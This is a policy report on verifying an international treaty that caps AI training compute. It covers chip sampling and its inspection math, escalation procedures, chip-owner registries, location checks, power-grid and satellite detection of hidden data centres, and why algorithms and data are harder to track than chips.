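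FlashProve and Song's system both cover inference only. Proving a training run would also mean proving the gradient calculations and weight updates, which involve far more computation than a single reply. Su and colleagues still consider cryptographic proofs too costly for routine training of large models. A treaty that limits training would therefore have to rely on re-execution for now, probably in a sealed facility. Proofs could help with models that a state refuses to bring into any shared building, as long as the treaty only requires verifying which model produced a particular reply.

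## Inspecting a sample of chips and handling mismatches

Inspectors have to examine some of the chips to find out whether the chips in the racks wrote the records that a prover hands over, and whether the prover handed over all of them. Re-execution and cryptographic proofs do not show either, because they test only the records that were handed over.

### What happens at an inspection

In Shavit's scheme, the prover first reports the hashes that its chips have logged, along with hashes of the matching training transcripts. Only then does the verifier choose which chips to inspect. If the prover knew the choice beforehand, it could report truthfully on those chips and invent the rest. At each chosen chip, the inspector does three things:

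1. **Confirms the serial number.** Manufacturers often burn this number into the chip, where an inspector can read it both electronically and by eye. A match shows that this is the chip the verifier asked for and that the prover has not secretly sold it.
2. **Reads the log.** The inspector copies the hashes stored on the chip and compares them with those the prover reported. A hash that appears on the chip but not in the report means that the prover left something out.
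3. **Checks for tampering.** The inspector examines the packaging and the parts of the chip that verify its firmware.

A prover could run its chips for months without logging and install the approved firmware the day before the inspection. Shavit therefore suggests that chips also attest to their firmware at earlier dates.

The inspector can travel to the data centre, or the prover can send the chip to a neutral site. AI chips sit in servers that technicians can easily remove, and the prover can take out the disks first. Shavit expects that some provers would rather send chips to a neutral site than let a rival's inspectors into the building.

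The verifier needs a complete list of chips to draw a random sample, because a chip missing from the list can never be drawn. Nuclear inspectors work from a Physical Inventory Listing, in which a facility records the type, quantity, form and location of all its nuclear material and any changes since the last report. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes that data centre operators confidentially submit a similar "hardware inventory report". Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand one.

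### How many chips to inspect

A large training run leaves evidence on many chips, so inspectors need to find only one of them. Shavit worked out how many random inspections this takes. The formula has eight symbols, shown here with values for a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| H | Size of run the verifier wants to catch, in FLOP | 3.14 × 10²³ |
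| a | FLOP one chip can perform in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ (an H100) |
| C | Number of chips the prover owns | 1,000 |
| T | Length of the training run, in days | 30 |
| Tₘ | Days between rounds of inspection | 30 |
| f | Average number of weight snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| p | Desired probability of catching the run | 0.9 |
| s | Chips to inspect in each round | To be calculated |

The calculation goes as follows:

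1. The run takes H/a chip-days, which is 3,634. Spread over T days, it needs at least H/(aT) chips, or about 121.
2. A chip drawn at random has a chance of H/(aTC) of being one of them, or 12.1%.
3. The chip also has to hold a snapshot from the run. Snapshots come at random, so the chance that a chip takes at least one between rounds is 1 − e^(−f × Tₘ), or 95%.
4. Multiplying these two chances gives q, the chance that a single inspection finds evidence. Here q is 11.5%.
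5. The chance that s inspections all miss is (1 − q)ˢ. A run that lasts for several rounds has to survive each of them, so the chance of missing it altogether is (1 − q) raised to the power s × T/Tₘ.
6. The verifier wants this chance to be no more than 1 − p. Solving for s gives

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)] × Tₘ/T

In the example, s is 18.8, so inspectors would examine 19 chips every 30 days. The formula gives about 229 inspections a year. Shavit's published figure is 243 because it uses the common approximation log(1 − q) ≈ −q, which works well when q is small.

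This approximation also makes the formula easier to understand, because T cancels out. With monthly rounds, 0.1 snapshots a day and 90% certainty, the verifier needs about 2.42 inspections a year for every run of size H that the prover's chips could complete in a year. A thousand H100s could complete about 100 GPT-3 training runs in a year, so the verifier would need roughly 243 inspections a year.

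Shavit's second example covers the whole world and assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. These chips could complete about 95,600 such runs in a year, so the verifier would need about 232,000 inspections. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, or about four every working day, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

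The guarantee applies only to runs that reach at least twice the threshold H. Snapshots from the first H FLOP don't prove a violation, because the prover could have stopped before crossing the threshold. A verifier that wants to catch runs just above a cap has to set H at half the cap and make twice as many inspections. Shavit thinks missing a run of less than twice the limit may not matter much, since a model's performance improves slowly as its training compute grows.

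### An example with 2026 figures

Shavit chose 10 million chips because it was more than five times the world's stock in 2022. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million by the end of 2025. These chips differ in speed, so it is easier to count them in *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s with the same total computing power. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

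Frontier training runs have grown too. According to New York Times figures cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly an octillion calculations (10²⁷ FLOP). Working continuously at full speed, the world's chips could complete about 540 such runs in a year. The verifier would therefore need about 1,300 inspections a year, which two inspectors could carry out.

The following table changes one assumption at a time, using the simplified formula.

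| Assumption | Inspections a year |
|---|---|
| Run of 10²⁷ FLOP, 0.1 snapshots a day, 90% certainty, monthly rounds | 1,300 |
| Run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for the older model Grok 4 | 2,600 |
| Run of 10²⁵ FLOP | 131,000 |
| Run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap in the MIRI draft | 1.3 million |
| 0.01 snapshots a day | 4,800 |
| 1 snapshot a day | 1,240 |
| 99% certainty | 2,600 |
| 50% certainty | 390 |
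| Weekly rounds | 2,500 |

The amount of inspection needed depends most on the size of the run to be caught. Enforcing the MIRI cap would take about 1,300 inspectors, nearly five times as many as the IAEA had, and even they could promise to catch only runs of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP or more. The required certainty matters less, because raising the chance of detection from 90% to 99% only doubles the work. When the penalty for cheating is five times the gain, a chance of detection just above one in five is enough to deter it, and about 130 inspections a year would provide that chance for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

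Taking snapshots more often than 0.1 times a day hardly helps, because at that rate 95% of the chips in a month-long run already hold at least one. Cutting the rate to 0.01 times a day avoids most of the interruptions to large training runs but requires 3.7 times as many inspections.

The chip count is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives ranges that mostly span a factor of about two, leaves out smaller manufacturers, and does not subtract chips that have gone out of service. Stanford HAI reports that the stock is also multiplying by 3.3 each year. Another year at that rate would raise the number of inspections from 1,300 to about 4,300, unless the runs of concern grew as well.

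A verifier may want to audit one company instead of the world. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents available to it at the end of 2025. Catching a run of 10²⁶ FLOP there would take between 750 and 1,900 inspections a year. But a government could make several companies each contribute a few chips to a secret run, and an audit of any one company would probably miss it. Shavit proposes treating all the provers as a single owner of the whole stock of chips, so the worldwide figure matters more for a treaty.

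### Attempts to beat the sample

Using fewer chips for longer does little to help a prover avoid detection. With half as many chips, each inspection is half as likely to find one, but the run lasts through twice as many rounds of inspection. Shavit calculated that stretching a run to 100 times its original length lowers the probability of detection by less than 5%.

Using more chips for less time doesn't help hide a run either, even though each chip is then less likely to take a snapshot. At half speed, about 770 H100s would take 30 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and about 730 of them would hold a snapshot. With 10,000 H100s, the run would take 2.3 days and leave snapshots on about 2,070 chips. Both runs produce the same total number of snapshots, but the larger cluster spreads them over more chips, leaving inspectors more chips with evidence to find.

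The formula assumes that the prover uses every chip at full speed. This is a cautious assumption, because real runs are less efficient and need more chips. At 40% utilisation, the run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 2.5 times as many chip-days, and about 520 inspections a year would be enough. Training with 8-bit numbers roughly doubles an H100's speed and therefore the number of inspections needed.

A less cautious assumption is that the tampering check always works. If the prover alters the logs on every chip in a forbidden run, inspectors have to notice the alteration. If they notice it on only one altered chip in ten, they need about ten times as many inspections. Attacks in 2025 and 2026 extracted attestation keys without damaging the processor, so a detection rate this low is a real possibility.

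The sample also has to be drawn at random from all chips. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 30 days needs about 386,000 H100s, or 2.3% of the world's stock. If operators could keep 2% of their chips out of the draw by reporting them as under repair, the prover could shield most of the run from inspection. The prover could also claim that a chosen chip had just left the building. Baker suggests requiring data centres to keep each chip for a minimum period after it arrives, so that the prover cannot always use this excuse. Inspectors would also watch the exits to stop staff from moving chips during a visit.

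The formula no longer holds if a verifier saves on travel by checking many chips at a few sites. Suppose there are 1,000 sites and the forbidden run occupies one of them. Inspectors who visit ten sites and check ten chips at each have only a 1% chance of visiting the right one. Checking 100 chips spread over the whole stock would give them close to a 90% chance of finding a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Bringing chips to a neutral site would make it practical to spread the sample that widely.

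### Mismatches that look alike

A snapshot that matches a forbidden model is nearly conclusive evidence of a violation. Most problems will be less clear. The table gives three examples, each of which could be a fault or a sign of cheating.

| Mismatch | Innocent explanation | Cheating that would look the same |
|---|---|---|
| A record is missing | The network connection failed | The prover deleted the record or bypassed the logger |
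| Re-execution gives a different result | The operator recorded the wrong software version or batch size | The prover declared a permitted job in place of the real one |
| A sensor stops reporting | Its power supply failed | Someone disconnected it during a forbidden job |

This ambiguity lets a cheater blame a malfunction, but Cankaya also warns that if the verifier treats every bug as a violation, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as an example of what can happen when governments escalate on ambiguous technical evidence.

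The formula gives the number of inspections needed for a 90% chance of finding at least one incriminating chip, but the prover could blame a single damaged log on a fault. For a 90% chance of finding at least two such chips, the verifier needs about 1.7 times as many inspections, and for at least three, about 2.3 times as many. For the run of 10²⁷ FLOP, that means 2,200 or 3,000 inspections a year instead of 1,300.

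After finding the first suspicious chip, inspectors would save effort by examining its neighbours instead of continuing to sample at random. Chips that train a model together usually sit close together, so if the prover had altered their logs, many of the neighbours would show the same damage. If faults damage the logs of 1% of chips when the prover is honest, and those faults are independent, the chance of finding three or more damaged logs among 20 neighbours is about one in a thousand.

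### False alarms across a million chips

Continuous monitors raise the same problem on a larger scale. Kimpson's current sensor gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one GPU (the type of AI chip Nvidia makes). At the same rate, a million GPUs would produce about 114,000 false alarms an hour. Reviewing them at one minute each would require about 1,900 people on duty at all times.

A single alarm is very weak evidence for that rate, because a monitor with a much lower or higher true rate could also have given one alarm by chance. The standard 95% range for a rate estimated from one event is about 2,900 to 630,000 alarms an hour across a million GPUs. Even this range is too narrow for a working data centre, because the chip was idle for most of the test. The 28 minutes of busy time are consistent with as many as 6.3 million false alarms an hour across a million busy GPUs. Weeks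 of recordings from many chips doing ordinary work would give a far better estimate.

Inspectors could reduce the alarms to a manageable number by grouping them. Large training runs use many chips at once, so a real violation should set off several monitors together, while independent false alarms rarely coincide. Suppose the million GPUs sit in 125,000 servers of eight, each GPU gives a false alarm once every 8.8 hours on average, and inspectors respond only when several GPUs in one server give an alarm within the same minute.

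| GPUs that must give an alarm in the same minute | False alarms across a million GPUs |
|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | About 113,000 an hour |
| 2 of 8 | About 750 an hour |
| 3 of 8 | About 3 an hour |
| 4 of 8 | About one every six days |

These figures depend on false alarms being independent, and many would not be. A software update could change the current drawn by every GPU in a building at once and set off all the monitors. Inspectors would need to know about updates in advance and record new baselines. A cheater could also exploit the rule by using only one or two GPUs in each server. The training traffic would then have to travel between servers, where network taps could record it.

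Combining different kinds of evidence is safer because a fault in one system is less likely to affect another. A current alarm is stronger evidence if the same server's chip-hours don't add up and its declared work fails re-execution. According to Krawec, the IAEA similarly compares a state's own reports with inspection results and other sources, such as satellite images and trade data, before it draws a conclusion.

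### An escalation procedure agreed in advance

Cankaya wants the parties to test the system before deployment to learn which false alarms are common and what causes them. They would also agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations, ending with a decision on whether a mismatch came from technical error or malice. Cankaya doesn't specify the steps, and asks experts how practice in verifying nuclear, chemical and biological weapons agreements could help.

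A possible starting point is how the IAEA handles suspicions about undeclared sites. Baker explains that under its basic safeguards agreements, the IAEA can either ask the state for more information or call for a *special inspection*.

Asking questions is useful even if a cheater lies, because the lie is a new claim that inspectors can check. Syria said that certain material was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the IAEA found shipping documents indicating that it was for filtering acid. Iran said that nothing had happened at a suspected site during a certain period, but satellite images contradicted this. Both countries also left some questions unanswered, which was informative too.

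Special inspections have worked less well. In practice, the IAEA calls for one only when it already has credible evidence of a violation, so it rarely does. It didn't call for one even after Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria. Later agreements, called Additional Protocols, make visits to suspected sites much easier politically. They also cut the notice for inspections at declared facilities from 24 hours to two, or less in exceptional circumstances.

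For a chip log, this argues for making early inspections routine. If a visit requires an accusation, officials will hesitate to order one and the prover will have a reason to refuse it. If the treaty says that a certain mismatch always leads to a visit, neither side has to accuse the other of anything. A procedure based on these lessons might look like this:

| Step | Action | Reason to continue |
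|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic recheck | Repeat the failed check on different equipment and compare it with other records | The mismatch remains |
| 2. Request for information | The prover explains the mismatch and supplies repair records and the data behind the hashes; the hardware stays in place | The explanation is missing, late or contradicted by other evidence |
| 3. Short-notice inspection | Inspectors arrive within two hours, examine the chip and its neighbours, and send any faulty part to a joint laboratory | The damage doesn't fit a known fault, or neighbouring chips share it |
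| 4. Wider disclosure | A sealed facility re-runs much more of the cluster's declared work from the period in question | Some of the cluster's activity is still unexplained |
| 5. Shutdown and finding | The chips stay off while a joint panel decides between error and violation | The parties decide on penalties |

The first step should resolve most cases. Rounding errors and random hardware faults seldom occur twice in the same place, so a second check will usually succeed. A forged transcript should fail again. So will one with wrongly recorded settings, but the prover can correct them at the second step and show that the work then matches.

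The deadlines have to depend on how quickly a state could break the treaty's limits. Russia had been developing a banned intermediate-range missile for about five years before the United States publicly accused it of a violation. According to Baker, the missile may not have been identifiable as a violation until late in its testing. The delay probably gave Russia no substantial strategic advantage, because five years after the accusation it had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles. A run that breaks the MIRI cap, however, could finish within days, so the first three steps would have to take only hours.

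The panel will be unable to explain some mismatches. It may know that a sensor failed, for example, but not why. If it can only choose between error and violation, it will be under pressure to guess. A third finding, "unexplained", would be more honest, but the prover should gain nothing from it.

### Violations disguised as faults

A careful cheater would keep its violations within the normal rate of faults. Suppose a state has a million H100s and the treaty tolerates missing records for 0.1% of chip-hours. The state could then run the equivalent of 1,000 chips without a log, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than 12 days at full speed. Inspectors who investigate only when faults exceed an agreed rate would not catch this cheater.

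The pattern of faults could reveal a hidden training run. Ordinary faults should occur on scattered chips at scattered times, while a training run needs a group of well-connected chips for days. The verifier should therefore look for faults that cluster in one part of the network, even when the total is within the limit. If the prover spread the faults out to look natural, it would have to train over slower links and send more traffic past the taps.

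A simpler remedy is to require the operator to switch off any chip whose monitor has failed until someone repairs the monitor. In the example, an honest state would lose 0.1% of its computing power, and the prover could no longer use a broken monitor to hide extra work. The verifier would need another sensor to confirm that the chip was off. If each chip had two independent sensors that were each broken 0.1% of the time, both would be broken on about one chip in a million at any moment. Each side could supply one of the two sensors, so that a flaw in one design would not disable both.

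The verifier could also abuse the procedure by rigging its sensors to give false alarms and using the resulting inspections to spy on a data centre. The prover should therefore receive a copy of the evidence behind every alarm, and the treaty could limit the number of short-notice visits that end without a finding. The limit would have to allow for accidental false alarms, which is another reason to measure their rate before the treaty takes effect. Inspectors who had used up their visits could not respond to the next alarm, and a prover might provoke false alarms to bring this about.

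## Finding chips that keep no log

A state could avoid every log by training a forbidden model on chips that the verifier does not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as forbidden runs get smaller, finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail. Tracking new chips and monitoring known ones remain effective for smaller runs, because the verifier already knows that those chips exist.

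### The chip-owner directory

Shavit proposes a *chip-owner directory*, a register that links the serial number of every AI chip to its current owner. A group of governments would run it together, because no single verifier can monitor factories in several countries. The directory would work as follows:

1. **Counting at the factory.** Cameras watch the key machines on each production line. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training. A new plant would need lithography machines, so governments could detect it by tracking those.
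2. **Tracking custody.** The factory sends its *wafers*, silicon discs that each hold many chips, to other companies for cutting and packaging. If any go missing, the last recorded holder has to answer for them.
3. **Recording the owner.** When a chip reaches its buyer, the directory links its serial number to that buyer.
4. **Recording changes.** Owners report resales and damaged chips. If one owner loses a large number, the governments investigate.
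5. **Sampling.** Inspectors who draw chips at random to read their logs also confirm that each chip is where the directory places it.

Suppose factories have made 1,000,000 chips. Owners hold 960,000, another 25,000 are in transit, and inspectors have watched 10,000 being destroyed. The other 5,000 are unaccounted for. If they were H100s running at half speed, they could reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than five days.

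If 1% of the directory's entries are wrong, a random check of 300 chips has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Sampling the directory cannot reveal chips that nobody entered, so the factory count has to be right. A plant might report good chips as defective and sell them secretly, so inspectors would have to monitor the scrapped chips as well.

The notes to a model treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It recommend beginning with monitoring the production of high-bandwidth memory and of the main processors, followed by packaging, testing and server assembly. Probably only two or three plants support the manufacturing process used for most AI chips. Those plants also make phone chips, but inspectors could easily tell the two apart, because AI chips have far more high-bandwidth memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices. If tracking proved infeasible, the parties could ban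 the production of new AI chips, though they would also lose the permitted uses of those chips.

### Chips that the directory would miss

A directory opened today would have to include the chips already in circulation. Epoch AI did not trace 4.5 million of them to a specific company. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of those to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. They expect that investigators could trace many of these chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

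States would have to declare their existing chips when they joined the treaty. Older chips will provide a shrinking share of the world's computing power. If the total keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, today's chips will provide about 30% of it in a year and 9% in two years. But until they wear out, they will still be able to train models as large as they can now.

Smugglers have already moved large numbers of chips despite a government's efforts to stop them. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. That is about 2% of the world's stock. If they were all H100s running together at half speed, they could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run, about the size of GPT-6 Astra's, in less than two months.

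The estimate is very uncertain because researchers extrapolate from the ten or more schemes that prosecutors and journalists have exposed, and nobody knows what share of all schemes those are. An American AI chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it. A directory would at least show which company had the chip last.

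A state that makes its own chips does not need to smuggle them. The United States has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, but Tang and Tran (2026) found in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that this did not appear to change China's push to build its own AI hardware and software. Koopmanschap and Barten believe that nobody could currently hide a factory for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. China's known factories are a bigger concern for the directory, because Beijing would presumably admit foreign inspectors only in return for the same access to American plants.

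Even an accurate factory count fails if the buyer lies about who it is. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that Huawei obtained over two million chips from TSMC through front companies.

Shavit's scheme leaves out consumer graphics cards because monitoring them would mean policing people's home computers, which he considers ethically unacceptable. A gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 does about a sixth as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, and its links to other cards are slower. Even so, 1,000 of these cards running at a quarter of their peak speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine months. Shavit accepts that consumer cards and older chips together set a minimum size for the runs that his system can reliably detect.

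### What location verification can show

The directory records where a chip should be, and *location verification* tests whether it is there. *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares five kinds of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. The researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. According to Tavenner, who interviewed one of them, only physical inspections and one form of geolocation met all four criteria.

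In this form, called *ping-based location verification*, a trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with its secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres and cannot be in China. The operator can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that this method gives a maximum distance to the chip but not its exact location.

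CSET compared the costs of pings and physical inspections in more than ten million simulated scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. CSET therefore favours pings as the main method and inspections as a follow-up. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* also describes pings as feasible and relatively cheap, since chipmakers could add them through software alone, and recommends combining them with a central chip registry.

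The CSET researchers expect location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but not to stop it. They say pings have serious limitations, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that pings reveal little while chips are being shipped or stored. A chip that stops replying might be broken, in a warehouse or in a secret data centre. A stolen key would also let another computer answer from the approved building.

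A chip's location also does not show how it is being used. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

### The US Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which would require location checks for exported American chips, was not law as of 9 December 2026. The House of Representatives had included it in its final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The bill's text came out on 8 December, and Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the House could vote that week. The bill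 would then need the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. That version gave the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, up from 180 days in the original bill. The options included pings and periodic on-site audits. Rehman objects that an owner could move chips before an expected audit, and calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the Act passes.

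The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

The Act is meant to help the US government find out whether American chips have gone to countries it wants to keep them from, not to verify a treaty. It would give China no information about data centres in the United States, because the March version covered only chips sent to or transferred within foreign countries. It also does not require chips to record their work. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill, points out that nobody may interpret it as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism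 that disables chips outside a permitted area.

It could still help a later treaty. The March version allowed the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants to make this record compulsory, because treaty verifiers could use it as a starting point for their own directory.

### Training spread over many sites

Chips missing from the directory can be spread across several buildings. Training normally needs constant traffic between chips, but a method called DiLoCo reduces it by dividing the chips into *islands*, each with its own copy of the model. Each island trains separately for many steps before the islands combine their changes.

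Exchanging weights less often makes slow links much less of a bottleneck. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes and take about 19 minutes to send over an internet connection of one gigabit per second. If a training step takes ten seconds and the groups of chips exchange weights after every step, the chips spend 99% of their time waiting. If they exchange weights every 500 steps, they spend about 18% of their time waiting. With the same interval at 25 gigabits per second, the most that the MIRI draft allows between unregistered groups of chips, the share falls below 1%.

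Memory is a tighter constraint, because each island has to hold the whole model. The MIRI draft lets a group of chips go unregistered only if it has less than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so such an island could hold a model of up to about 80 billion parameters. A developer could partly make up for the small size by training on more data, which takes more FLOP. Parshall (2026) notes in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that a determined state might instead solder extra memory onto its chips' circuit boards.

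Parshall found in simulations that splitting a run barely changes the total computation unless the run is spread across many islands with little memory and slow links. Nobody knows exactly how much computation splitting adds for the largest models. The examples in Ansari's 2026 review were much smaller, with up to 10 billion parameters. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²² FLOP. That is 6% of the MIRI cap, but the draft still requires approval and monitoring for a run that large.

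A larger network of a hundred islands, each with 16 H100s running at half speed, would reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks if splitting the work caused no loss of efficiency. The network would be illegal under the MIRI draft, which counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are. But each island would look like a small, exempt installation, and the sale of the chips would not reveal their later use.

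A developer could also rent the islands from several cloud providers, each of which would see only a modest job. If those chips kept logs, the verifier could connect the jobs. All the islands hold the same weights just after an exchange, so the treaty could require each one to log a hash of its weights then, and matching hashes from two providers would reveal the shared run. A cheater could avoid a match by changing each copy of the weights slightly, but would then have to explain the change when the verifier re-ran the work. This check doesn't work on chips that keep no log, so the verifier would have to find the buildings that house them.

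### Satellites and electricity records

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that would look out of place on a building of its size. Smaller sites use the same equipment as ordinary businesses.

| H100s at the site | Approximate power | What an outsider might notice | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at half speed |
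|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Very large power supply and cooling plant | Less than 6 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant on a fairly small building | 2.3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hotels and hospitals | 23 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | About 8 months |
| 16 | 26 kW, including cooling | High, constant electricity use | About 4 years |

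These limits apply to sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100s in one place, though the upper end would be difficult. The 10-megawatt limit also comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Electricity records could reveal even small islands of unlogged chips. A 16-chip island uses about as much power as 20 American households, so it would be practically impossible to hide in a home. Parshall estimates that 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use at least that much on average. But most businesses use far less at night, while an island runs constantly. Among 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six used power about as steadily. An operator could imitate office hours by running the chips half the time, but would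 then need twice as many to do the same work.

Power companies have found hidden sites of this size before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its network with the total on customers' meters and used the differences to locate the thefts. It cut theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that a typical site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as a 16-chip island.

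An island is harder to find behind the meter of a factory or hospital that uses at least five times as much power. Inspectors would then have to visit buildings. Suppose 200,000 buildings are large enough to hide an island. If there are 100 islands, about 5,900 random visits give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If there are only ten, the same chance takes about 52,000 visits. Parshall calculates that many scenarios would need about 30,000 visits, which is how many workplace safety inspections the US government carries out each year. Finding one island would not reveal the others, though its network connections might lead to them.

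Parshall's main concern is a private group hiding from its own government. A rival state would be harder to catch this way, because it controls the power companies and could falsify their records. It could also generate its own electricity, a possibility Parshall leaves for future work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s.

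### Informants and the number of missing chips

People may reveal a site that satellites and meters miss. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers spies, leaks, whistleblowers and official interviews highly feasible within a year. Baker and colleagues would add news reports, social media posts and the records of companies that supply specialised parts to data centres. They would also check declared data centres for hidden rooms.

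Small sites have fewer workers who could report them. If each worker independently has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, a site with 100 workers has a 63% chance of being reported that year, and a site with ten has about a 10% chance. A government can lower these chances by choosing loyal staff and threatening anyone who speaks out.

Because a state can divide its chips among many small sites, the number of missing chips limits the size of a secret run more reliably than any method of finding buildings. The million or so chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think may be unaccounted for could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 23 days, if they were all H100s working together at half speed. To rule out a run of that size within a year, the verifier would have to be confident that fewer than about 63,000 H100s were missing. For the MIRI cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit would be about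 63 H100s.

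## Why algorithms and data are harder to track than chips

The limit of about 63 missing H100s assumes that a dangerous model takes at least 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Better algorithms and data keep lowering the computing needed for a given capability, and a state can improve both without acquiring more chips.

### Four properties compared

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) rates the inputs to AI training on four properties, based on judgement rather than measurement.

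| Property | Computing power | Data | Algorithms | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can detect it | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Someone can withhold it | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Someone can measure it | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| It comes from few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

Running 10,000 H100s requires a conspicuous cooling plant, but ten trillion tokens of text, at about four bytes each, fit on two 20-terabyte hard drives. A description of a better training method might take up a few printed pages, and a researcher could remember the main idea.

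Information is also hard to withhold because it can be copied. Unlike stealing a chip, stealing a dataset can leave the owner's copy in place. Owners of private data can protect it with contracts and criminal law, but these work poorly across borders and cannot undo publication. Algorithms are even harder to withhold. Sastry and colleagues cite the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

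Anyone can count the tokens in a dataset, but a model may learn less from a trillion tokens of carelessly selected web text than from a much smaller, well-chosen set. The value of a new algorithm becomes clear only when someone tests it.

Training text comes from all over the internet, unlike advanced chips, though some valuable data have identifiable suppliers. Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025, and sales on that scale are recorded in invoices. Leading developers also publish less about their algorithms than they once did. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much computing as others to reach the same capability, partly because of methods that companies keep secret. This secrecy slows the spread of the methods but also keeps verifiers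 from learning that they exist.

### What a log can reveal about methods and data

If a model is trained on logged chips, a verified training transcript shows the data and settings that produced it. According to Shavit, the transcript could reveal, for example, whether the training text contained code for cyberattacks and what share of the training steps used reinforcement learning. A treaty could therefore ban certain data or methods in large training runs, with a realistic way to check compliance.

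Under Article IV of the MIRI draft, a developer would have to give inspectors supervised access to all the code and data before any run above 10²² FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to confirm that the code used only techniques on an approved list, then approve the run in writing. An unfamiliar technique would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

Ideas and datasets leave no evidence in the logs until someone uses them in a logged run, and developing an idea may take very little computing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer was already 26 times as efficient at a scale of 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which takes one H100 30 seconds at full speed.

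A state could test a new method at this scale, record it, and later use it for a forbidden run in a hidden data centre or after leaving the treaty. Until then, its declared chips would show no violation.

### The falling FLOP requirement

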